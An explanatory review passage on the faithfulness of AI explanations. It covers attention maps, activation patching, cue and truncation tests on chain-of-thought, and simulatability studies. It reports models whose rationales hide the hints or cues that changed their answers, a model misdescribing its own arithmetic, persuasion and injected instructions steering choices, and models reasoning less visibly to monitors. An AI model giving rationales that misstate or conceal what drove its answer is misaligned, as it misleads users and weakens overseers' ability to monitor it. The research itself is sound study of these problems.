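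In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and with an empty input it is 0.50. Retention is therefore 0.22 divided by 0.28, or 79%. They then repeated the calculation for 50 random word sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the highlighted words beat, so a method no better than chance would score about 50%.

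The result depended heavily on how they got rid of the other words. They either deleted them, which leaves an unnatural fragment, or replaced them with words from other texts. These are three of the win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, relation between two sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, relation between two sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |

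In the first row, attention appears faithful by one test and worse than chance by the other. The two results differ by 44 percentage points, even though the model and the highlighted words are the same. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and trusting a verdict only where they agree, as they do in the last row.

In the deletion tests, the highlighted words did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. In 16 of those 18, the win rate was between 40% and 50%, so the highlighting was closer to useless than to systematically wrong. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18 and attention for only 4. The gradient had usually been the better guide in Serrano and Smith's small classifiers, but that advantage doesn't carry over reliably to larger models.

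Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether highlights that match human judgement are more faithful. Their sentence-pair dataset includes the words that people marked as their own reasons. Across three models, the overlap between these words and the highlighted ones had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value). This is direct evidence that a map isn't more likely to be faithful because it shades the words a person would have chosen, so a director who is reassured to see "six designers" shaded is judging the map's plausibility. The evidence covers only one dataset, however, and the win rate is an imperfect measure.

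Removing words can distort a comparison between methods in another way. In some tests, the software keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that a method that gives higher scores overall then keeps more of the text, and can look better for that reason alone. Suppose one method scores three words 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09. Both rank the words in the same order, but on average the first keeps half of them and the second about 30%.

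The paper corrects this by raising each method's scores to the power that makes their average equal a chosen target. For a target of 0.5, raising the second method's scores to the power 0.5 gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and the two methods tie, as they should. With this correction, a new method that combines gradients with attention did well on Llama and Mistral models in tests that removed the important words. In tests that kept only the important words, no method was consistently best. The second result is probably more reliable, because the same researchers designed both the correction and the new method.

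### What researchers learn by changing a head

An attention map shows where a model attended, but not whether that attention caused the advice. If the word "designers" is dark on the map whenever a model recommends distinctive products, attention to that word might be producing the recommendation. A preference stored in the model's parameters might instead be producing it, with the attention to "designers" having no effect. The map would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the attention, hold everything else fixed and see whether the recommendation changes.

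The usual technique is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two prompts and copies one internal quantity from the first run into the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this allows definitive causal claims, whereas observation finds only correlations.

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) give an example from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. When the prompt asks for the fruit in a list, certain heads attend to the fruit. The researchers copied these heads' queries into a run on another prompt, which asked for the vehicle in a different list. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list, and the model chose it in about 86% of cases. So these queries carry the instruction to look for a fruit, and the model acts on it. Copying the queries almost never worked for finding words that rhyme,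 which must depend on something else.

A choice between options is closer to the manufacturer's problem. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied questions with four possible answers that models got right until the prompt included a persuasive passage in favour of a wrong one. They ran the persuasive prompt again and again, each time replacing the output of one component $c$ with its output from a neutral version of the prompt. They scored each component by how much probability the correct answer regained:

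$$R(c) = \text{average of } \big[\,p_{\text{correct}}(\text{persuasive prompt, } c \text{ replaced}) - p_{\text{correct}}(\text{persuasive prompt})\,\big]$$

Nearly all components scored close to zero. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the recovery, and in Llama 3 the strongest was head 24 of layer 17. Further interventions showed that these heads copy whichever option they attend to rather than weighing evidence, and that earlier heads that respond to keywords in the persuasive passage redirect their attention. Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism in four families of open models, and also when the models had to pick the best of four web pages, one with an added instruction to favour it.

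An attention map is informative for that one head, because the option it shades darkest is generally the one the model will choose. Researchers know this only because they intervened in the model, and the map still doesn't show why the model chose that option. The experiment covered single-letter answers to factual questions, in cases selected because persuasion had worked. It is uncertain whether a few heads play a similar role when a model writes two pages on whether to compete on price.

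Interventions also have limits. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that changing one head often didn't alter the answer, because other heads compensated. When the question came before the list instead of after it, the heads they had identified had little effect, apparently because the model had already marked the matching items while processing the list. Moving the director's question to the top of the prompt could therefore change which heads matter.

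A model that reasons in writing can do without attention heads that it needs to answer directly. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of abstract visual puzzles, found that switching off three heads in Google's Gemma 4 26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. With the same heads off, the model got every answer right when it could reason in writing first. An explanation of how a model answers directly may therefore not apply when it writes out its reasoning first, as many current models do before giving advice.

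*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows how badly a correlation can mislead, even at the level of attention heads. Alam examined a method that scores heads by their supposed contribution to social bias, where an answer is "unfair" if it picks one of two social groups as, for example, more trustworthy. In a Qwen model, these scores had a correlation of −0.95 with scores Alam calculated from answer length alone, so the method seemed to have found heads that respond to length.

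Alam then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length, which produced the long unfair answers and short fair ones that the original data lacked. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores. Most of the overall variation came from which prompt the model had received, which also produced the apparent effect of length. Switching off the supposed bias heads didn't make the answers fairer. Switching off heads that scored highly on fair answers did eliminate the model's tendency to decline such questions, so the experiment could detect an effect where there was one.

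All of these experiments require access to the model's internals. The director can only change the prompt and compare the answers, but doing so directly tests how the words influence the advice.

### What readers make of highlighted words

People also seem to prefer sentences to shaded words. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for a system that detects fake product reviews. The shading came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output score back through the layers to the input, not from raw attention maps. A language model wrote the sentences. Its instructions drew on interviews with ten people about how they judge a review, and covered cues such as how much first-hand detail the review gives and whether the emotion seems believable.

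The 166 participants rated the written explanations better for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and help with decisions. The task was hard for highlights because fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. The written explanations also had the advantage of using the readers' own criteria, so Naveed and colleagues don't claim that written explanations are better in general.

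They measured participants' opinions, including whether an explanation would help them decide, but not whether anyone became better at spotting fake reviews. Such opinions are a poor guide to faithfulness. The three students in the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. They gave the ordinary maps 3.00 and the maps that concealed the use of gender 2.67.

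## Do generated rationales mention what swayed the model?

In cases where researchers know what swayed the model, the generated rationale usually doesn't mention that influence. When they add an irrelevant hint to a question and the hint changes the model's answer, the rationale tends to give other reasons for the new answer. Researchers disagree about how much this proves, because a rationale can omit one cause of an answer and still describe others correctly.

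### The cue test

The managing director asked whether the kitchen-scale firm should compete on price or on distinctive products. Naming distinctive products first would change nothing about the firm, so the order of the options is a cue that should have no effect on the advice. To find out whether the model's rationales disclose such a cue, the director could:

1. ask the question in its original order and record the recommendation
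2. ask it again with the two options reversed
3. keep the cases where the recommendation followed the order (if, say, the model tends to favour whichever option comes last)
4. count how many rationales in those cases mention the order.

Step 3 matters because omitting a cue from the rationale is correct if the cue had no effect. These steps, unlike the experiments on attention heads, don't require access to the model's internals.

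Random sampling makes step 3 harder. Suppose the director asks the question 100 times in each order, and the model recommends low prices 15 times when they come first and 35 times when they come last. The order then accounts for about 20 of the 35 recommendations, but the director can't tell which 20. If four of the 35 rationales mention the order, the disclosure rate is at most about 4 in 20.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, avoid this problem by having the software always pick the most probable token, so that each prompt has a single answer. They add a cue $h$ that points to an answer the model did not originally give. If $c_h$ is the rationale the model then writes, the quantity of interest is:

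$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the answer switches to the cued one and } c_h \text{ mentions } h}{\text{cases where the answer switches to the cued one}}$$

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Some of their prompts suggested an answer, and others included worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models' answers followed these cues, but their reasoning gave other grounds. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the result with a simplified case. A model correctly works out that 3! (3 × 2 × 1) is 6, but when the user suggests that the answer is 3, it writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3. The suggestion has changed the working as well as the answer, so a reader who sees only the working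 would think the model had made an arithmetic mistake.

### Cutting short and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on what its rationale says, whereas a cue test checks whether the rationale leaves something out. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chatbot eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 reasoning traces for each question, mostly three to six sentences long. They then cut each trace short at various points and had the model answer from what remained. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence of the trace and had the model continue from there.

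In one question, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model was clearly using its written reasoning in this case.

On other questions the model hardly used the trace. The two scores below run from 0 to 1. Each is roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut or corrupted the trace, averaged over all the places where they did so.

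| Questions | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its reasoning mainly on the sets where it did badly without reasoning. Consistent with this, on seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger one did. Lanham and colleagues checked this on sums, where they could control the difficulty, and found that models relied less on their reasoning when the sums were easier or the models were larger.

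They also tested whether the traces helped for some reason other than their content. Replacing a trace with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not help. Rewording the traces left accuracy about the same, so the specific wording probably did not carry hidden information.

Strategic advice may be more like the science questions than the algebra, because models have such a strong preference in advance rather than because it is easy. If the preference for differentiation settles the recommendation before the model starts reasoning, cutting the passage about the designers would not change the recommendation. A researcher could check this on an open-weight model, but the director cannot, because commercial services do not let users edit the trace.

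Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that neither outcome of these tests settles whether a trace is faithful. A model might choose an answer immediately for the same reason it later writes down. Parcalabescu and Frank add that when reasoning barely improves accuracy, an unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have worked it out again from the question.

### Models trained to reason at length

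Newer models write much longer traces, but Chen, Benton and colleagues tested leading reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found low rates of disclosure even where a hint had clearly influenced the answer. However, Zaman and Srivastava report that Chua and Evans found in the same year that models trained to reason for longer mention cues more often.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on science and general-knowledge questions. They used three cues: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, a metadata tag containing an answer, and black squares marking an answer. For every combination of model, question set and cue, at least 80% of the rationales omitted the cue that had changed the answer, and with the tags and squares nearly all did. The researchers used another language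 model to check whether each rationale mentioned the cue. Its labels matched their own reading only 80% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but an error of that size would not turn a low disclosure rate into a high one.

A trace can also disclose less because the model writes down less of its reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (researchers at OpenAI, 2026) report that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it out.

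### Is an omission a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the low disclosure rates to argue against the usual conclusion from them. A model's computation is spread across an enormous number of operations, so any short account in words must leave most of it out. They argue that a rationale that omits the cue may be incomplete rather than false.

Suppose the model discusses low prices at greater length because they were named last, and the longer discussion produces enough points in their favour to change the recommendation. The rationale would correctly report those points and omit only why low prices got the longer discussion.

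Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a cue's effect on the answer could pass through a rationale that never mentioned the cue. Some of these rationales did affect the answer, because when they were replaced with three dots, it changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases for one model with the black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They generated 128 rationales per question and estimated the chance that at least one out of $k$ would mention the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 0.9 for Google's Gemma 3 at $k = 16$, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For the tags and the squares, extra samples made little difference. They argue that the rise suggests the rationales are incomplete, because more attempts would not help a model whose rationales were truly unfaithful.

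But if each rationale independently mentions the cue with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ rationales mentions it is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 1/8$ and $k = 16$, that is 0.88. This chance rises with $k$ for any $p$ above zero, whatever the other rationales are like. A flat line means only that $p$ is close to zero. The director reads only one rationale, so the chance that it mentions the cue is $p$.

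Whether a rationale is incomplete or false also matters less to the director than to a researcher. A rationale that omits the deciding cause poorly explains what produced the advice, even if every sentence in it is true. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing cue doesn't prove a rationale unfaithful, not that all rationales are faithful.

### Rationales that turn a cue into a merit

Managers also ask models to compare documents, such as proposals from two consultancies. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied five small open-weight models that compared two summaries of a text and explained their choice. In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better than the other. When the researchers asked only for a verdict and a short explanation, the models almost always picked a winner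 and gave reasons instead of declaring a tie.

If order had no effect, each position would win half the time when the texts were equally good. The most lopsided model, Mistral 7B, split about 55 to 45, and Gemma 2 9B split about 51 to 49. The net effect of order was small in these models, but this is weak evidence about how order affects a larger model choosing between two strategies.

Other cues had more effect. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with fluent but redundant text, which shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the cue, such as praising padding as "detail". Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone, without changing its content, had similar effects.

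The researchers also labelled the summaries by source, but swapped the labels, and then revealed the correct ones. Between 76% and 85% of the verdicts changed, although the texts stayed the same. Some models may have changed their verdict because the researchers asked again, so the labels may not explain all of the changes.

This experiment did not measure how often explanations mention the cue, so it gives no disclosure rate to compare with the others. It also suggests that a rationale can present an irrelevant cue as a merit. If the director's prompt gave three sentences to low prices and one to distinctive products, the model might recommend low prices as the "more developed" option. The rationale would then mention the effect of the cue, but not that the effect came from the wording of the prompt.

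### A case where researchers could look inside

All of these experiments infer what happened in the model from what it wrote. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers instead traced some of the internal computations of its model Claude. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that they did this because developers do not understand how models do most of what they do, since models learn their own strategies during training.

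One of the computations was the sum of 36 and 59. According to TechSpot, one part of the model estimated the total at about 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. People usually explain such sums this way, and the training text presumably contains many examples.

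Claude's account is plausible and describes a correct way to add, but it doesn't match what the researchers saw. A cue test would have missed the mismatch, because there was no cue and the answer was right. Changing the numbers would not have exposed it either. For 36 plus 58, the school method and the model would both give 94. An observer could even use the false account to predict the model's other sums, so an explanation can be useful for prediction without being faithful.

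This single sum cannot show how often models misdescribe their own computation, but it does show that a model can do so on a simple task, even when its answer is correct and there is no obvious reason for concealment. The manufacturer's sentence about designers could be wrong in the same way. The reason it gives for choosing distinctive products could be sound but have had no influence on the model's choice.

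### What tests of outputs can establish

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure whether a model is self-consistent, not whether its explanation matches its inner process, because they compare some outputs with others. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An answer and its explanation could agree even if the computations behind them used different parameters. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed from test to test, which would be odd if all the tests measured one property.

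The objection is stronger when an explanation passes a test than when it fails, because an explanation can pass and still be false, as with the sum. But if adding a professor's opinion changes the answer and the rationale never mentions the professor, the rationale has left out a real cause, whatever happened inside the model. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that disclosure rates are low. Parcalabescu and Frank also argue that a model may not recognise a cue that affects it, and that nobody should expect it to report what it does not recognise. That would help explain the omission, but the reader still wouldn't learn that the cue had affected the answer.

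Herrewijnen and colleagues object that the standard tests rest on three assumptions that do not suit language models. The first is that two models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way, and the second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. Random sampling and sensitivity to punctuation undermine both. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently. This fails when a model falls back on what it learned in training, as when it still labels a text positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling. Asking for an explanation can also change the model's answer.

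They conclude that researchers should use repeated runs and measure sensitivity to the prompt separately. The director would therefore add a third version of the question, with the original order but one comma removed. Suppose removing the comma changes the number of low-price recommendations by 18 in 100. The 20 extra recommendations under the reversed order would then be good evidence that the advice is unstable, but poor evidence that order in particular has any effect. The rationale does not mention this instability either.

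### Attempts at repair

The simplest fixes change the instructions. Tapwal and colleagues compared their basic prompt with one that told the models to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. They also tried a stricter procedure. The model first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, then scores the texts from the notes alone. It cannot change the notes afterwards, and its verdict must follow from the scores.

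| Procedure | Verdicts moved by padding | Explanations that fit the padding | Verdicts changed after correct labels appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with brief reasons | 4–11 points | 30–55% | 76–85% |
| Criteria considered first | 9–14 points | 48–70% | 76–82% |
| Notes fixed first | 0–2 points | 15–26% | 5–22% |

Asking the models to assess by criteria made them easier to sway with padding, perhaps because the criteria gave them more ways to reward it. A manager who asks a model to work through the pros and cons could have the same problem. Fixing the notes first greatly reduced the effect of padding, but it also produced ties in 82% to 94% of the equal pairs, which left fewer preferences for padding to sway. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so small differences between the procedures may be due to chance.

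Another approach uses input attribution to check or guide a rationale. Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, calculates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. It uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a token over all possible combinations of other tokens already present.

An invented example with two facts shows the calculation. Suppose the model recommends distinctive products with these probabilities:

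| Facts in the prompt | Probability of "distinctive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.70 |
| six designers only | 0.90 |
| low-cost plant only | 0.60 |
| both | 0.85 |

Adding the designers raises the probability by 0.20 when the plant is absent and by 0.25 when it is present, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.225. Adding the plant lowers the probability by 0.10 without the designers and by 0.05 with them, so its value is −0.075. The two values sum to 0.15, the difference between 0.85 and 0.70. If the designers also contributed most to the wording of the explanation, the CC-SHAP score would be high.

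A developer could also have the model write its rationale from these values. Herrewijnen and colleagues see promise in using language models to put technical explanations into ordinary words, but warn that the model may exaggerate, omit or invent causes. They recommend checking the text against the original scores. The scores may also be wrong, since the attribution methods in the previous section often disagreed with one another or gave weight to irrelevant text. A rationale based on a wrong attribution would repeat the error and make it more persuasive.

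Even a correct attribution would omit the most important number in the example. The model recommends distinctive products 70% of the time before it is given either fact, and the Shapley values divide up only the remaining 0.15. A rationale guided by them would correctly list the designers as a factor in favour and the plant as a factor against, but it would not include the general leaning that Romasanta and colleagues found unless the developer also reported the 70% starting figure.

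Chuang, Wang and colleagues, in *FaithLM*, try to improve explanations without removing words from the input. They reason that contradicting a faithful explanation should shift the model's prediction. In the manufacturer's case, a researcher could tell the model that rivals would find the designers' skills easy to copy, and see whether it still recommends distinctive products. But some models go along with whatever the user tells them, and might change their advice even if the contradicted reason had played no part in the original answer. The test would be more convincing if the researcher also contradicted a reason the model had not given and found that the advice stayed the same.

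### When does a rationale count as an explanation?

In response to these difficulties, Herrewijnen and colleagues ask researchers to consider whether a rationale helps people act, as well as whether it is faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is stricter about what to call generated rationales. It discusses models that explain people's decisions, but much of its argument also applies to models that explain their own.

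The paper separates three achievements that need different evidence. A model predicts decisions if it gets the choices right. It generates rationales if readers find its reasons coherent and plausible. It explains a decision only if there is evidence that its account reflects what produced the choice. A model could do the first two without the third, because it could predict the choice one way and then attach a persuasive story to it. Wang accepts that such a story may be useful to a reader, which is compatible with Herrewijnen and colleagues' proposal, but does not count usefulness as evidence of explanation.

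People are not always better than models at explaining their choices. Wang cites experiments in which participants gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched. Cognitive scientists have long treated people's accounts of their decisions as data to check, not as direct access to the causes, and Wang wants the same caution with models.

Wang requires a successful claim of explanation to have a definite target, such as sensitivity to losses, and evidence that a mere storyteller could not have produced. "The model weighed the firm's strengths" is too vague to test, but the director can test "The model would have recommended low prices if the firm had no designers" by deleting the mention of designers and asking again several times.

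The director can also test whether a model that did not make the choice would justify it in the same way. This second model receives the original prompt and the recommendation, and writes reasons for it. If it too writes that rivals would find the designers' skills hard to copy, the first model's sentence is no evidence of how that model reached its advice, because the sentence can be written from the prompt and the recommendation alone. The director could then tell the second model that the recommendation was low prices. It would probably write just as easily that the firm's cheap plant gives it an advantage few rivals can match.

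## Do generated rationales predict what the model would advise in other cases?

They often do, at least when the model is choosing between two answers to a simple question. Other language models that read a model's rationale for one answer get better at predicting its answers to similar questions. People hardly improved in a small study, and none of these experiments used strategic advice.

The tests are based on the idea that a reason for advice in one case should also affect the advice in other cases. If the model recommended distinctive products because rivals would find the designers' skills hard to copy, it should be less likely to recommend such products to a similar firm with no designers. The managing director could predict this from the rationale, but not from the recommendation alone.

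*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) treats predicting a model's other answers from its explanation as a test of faithfulness. Knowing why a model gave one answer should make its other answers easier to predict, which researchers call simulatability. This can hold even when the model follows a crude rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". If the explanation is accurate, a reader can predict every refusal.

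### Predicting with and without the rationale

The test has five steps:

1. A model answers a question and writes a rationale.
2. The researchers choose a nearby case, which differs from the first in a few details.
3. A predictor, usually another language model, sees the original question, the model's answer and the nearby case, and predicts how the model will answer the nearby case.
4. The predictor tries again, this time with the rationale as well.
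5. The model answers the nearby case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the rationale minus its accuracy without it. A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can't gain more than 5 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised simulatability gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

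If rationales raise accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80, the normalised gain is 0.05 divided by 0.25, or 0.20. In 100 cases, the predictor makes 20 errors instead of 25, a net reduction of one fifth. The rationales might have corrected 12 predictions and made 7 others wrong. A score of 1 means that every prediction was correct with the rationales, and a negative score means that the rationales lowered accuracy.

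### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including leading commercial models of late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about people, from which the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee would leave, or whether a bank's customer would open a term deposit. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

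A typical employee is a married woman under 30 with a bachelor's degree and an entry-level research job, who earns less than $3,000 a month. The nearby case is another employee in the same dataset who differs in at most two features. Taking both cases from the data avoids absurd combinations, such as an executive on an entry-level salary, which can arise when researchers edit one feature at a time.

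Rationales helped for every model. The table shows averages over five predictors, and its first two rows show the lowest and highest of the 18 gains.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 points | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 points | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 points | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 points | 28.4% |
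| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 points | 28.4% |

In the Qwen family, larger models wrote more predictive rationales, but the commercial models showed no such trend, and the highest-scoring model had only 4 billion parameters.

The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' rationales made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

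Random variation in the answers explains only part of the shortfall from 100%. Mayne and colleagues had two of the models answer the questions repeatedly, then calculated how well a predictor would do if it always predicted the model's most likely answer. Its normalised gain would be 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The gain from the rationales was about 35% for each model.

A high score doesn't mean the answers are right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct about only 37% of the employees, and a rationale that let the reader predict all its answers would have included the mistakes.

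### Rationales that misled every predictor

Roughly 5% to 15% of rationales, depending on the model, were followed by wrong predictions from all five predictors. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. Mayne and colleagues call these rationales highly misleading, which is slightly too strong because their count includes predictions that would have been wrong even without the rationale.

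In one of the moral dilemmas, for example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women of the same professions who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. Its rationale was that the car should not make an active manoeuvre that endangers people outside it.

The researchers then swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and making the men the pedestrians. Every reason in the rationale still applied, so a reader would expect the same choice. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions, though the rationale had not mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same pair of choices with a similar rationale. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for two matching reversals.

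Unlike this example, the wider results mostly don't suggest that rationales conceal social bias. In the income predictions, rationales were more likely to mislead when the nearby case changed the person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task.

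### Why the researchers gave up cues

A cue test can use only cases where the cue changed the answer. If a professor's opinion changes 200 of a model's 1,000 answers, the disclosure rate is calculated from 200 rationales. If it changes only four of a better model's answers, the rate is calculated from four, and the test provides no information about the other 996.

Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. In an online summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 began to reliably ignore the usual cues and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic acknowledged in its published report on that model that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Nearby cases avoid the problem because they change facts that ought to matter, so even a perfect adviser would give different answers across them.

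The argument is convincing for crude cues in the best commercial models, but cues still work on at least one large open model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and found 150 exam questions on which a cue strongly shifted its answers, and 150 moral judgements that shifted when the user stated an opinion. Cue tests also show whether something that should be irrelevant affected the answer, which tests on nearby cases don't.

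### Who does the predicting?

The size of the gain depends on the predictor. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, predictors without rationales expected the answer to change too often. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was given the rationale, the share of unchanged answers it wrongly expected to change fell from 35% to 18%. A rationale could reduce these errors just by making the first answer look settled, without revealing what the answer depended on.

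Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and gained less from rationales. Rationales raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. These gains are about 34% and 23% of the maximum possible improvement for each model. Some of the benefit in the headline results is therefore due to weak predictors.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used pairs of slightly different yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car and whether it could outrun a sports car. Predictors saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second. Rationales raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model predictor and about 15 points for a stronger one, while people gained the least.

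Hong and Roth also recruited 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. With the rationales, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. The difference is 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read a rationale that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a rationale that persuades without indicating what the model will do.

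The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. The model predictors could apparently decline to guess, so part of their improvement may come from guessing more often. GPT-4 is also an old model, and better rationales might help people more. But a model predictor agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of these yes-or-no predictions, so improvement in model predictors is weak evidence that people would improve too. Hong and Roth don't claim that the rationales are faithful.

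Language models used as predictors may also ignore the explanation and solve the problem themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted how text classifiers would label passages. The classifiers labelled half of the passages correctly, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the labels, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifiers' errors without any explanation. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

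That shortcut raises the score obtained without explanations, which tends to hide how much a good explanation helps. But preventing it can make a poor explanation look better than it is. When Poché and colleagues replaced the labels with "Class 1" and "Class 2", the best-scoring explanation just revealed the labels' real names and contained nothing about how the classifier reached its decisions.

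### Which kind of explanation predicts best?

Results differ on whether a reasoning trace predicts more than the shorter rationale that a user sees. For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues found that the rationale predicted more. It averaged 135 words, against 722 for the trace, and the prompt had asked for the important factors. Hong and Roth found no clear difference on their general-knowledge questions.

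They got a very different result in a later study of reading comprehension. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked small open models two questions about the same passage and had GPT-5 mini predict the second answer. These were the gains for one Llama model:

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 points |
| Most influential sentence of the passage | 16.9 points |
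| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 points |
| Most influential word of the passage | −0.3 points |

An input attribution method identified the influential words and sentences by changing the text and measuring the effect on the answer. A single word gave the predictor almost no useful information, even though the method had ranked it as the most important. This is a problem for maps that shade words, in addition to the doubts about whether they shade the right ones.

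The long reasoning may have done well here because it included facts from the passage that were also relevant to the second question. Advice on a firm's strategy involves no such second question about the same text, so the result is weak evidence about whether the withheld reasoning traces would help the director.

### Testing reasons by editing real prompts

Most conversations with a chatbot are unlike records with a few fixed features. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system, CHIVE, that works on ordinary prompts, most of them from real users. It collects 30 responses to each prompt. An investigating model looks for surprising behaviour in them, proposes causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and compares the new responses with the old. A separate check assesses whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

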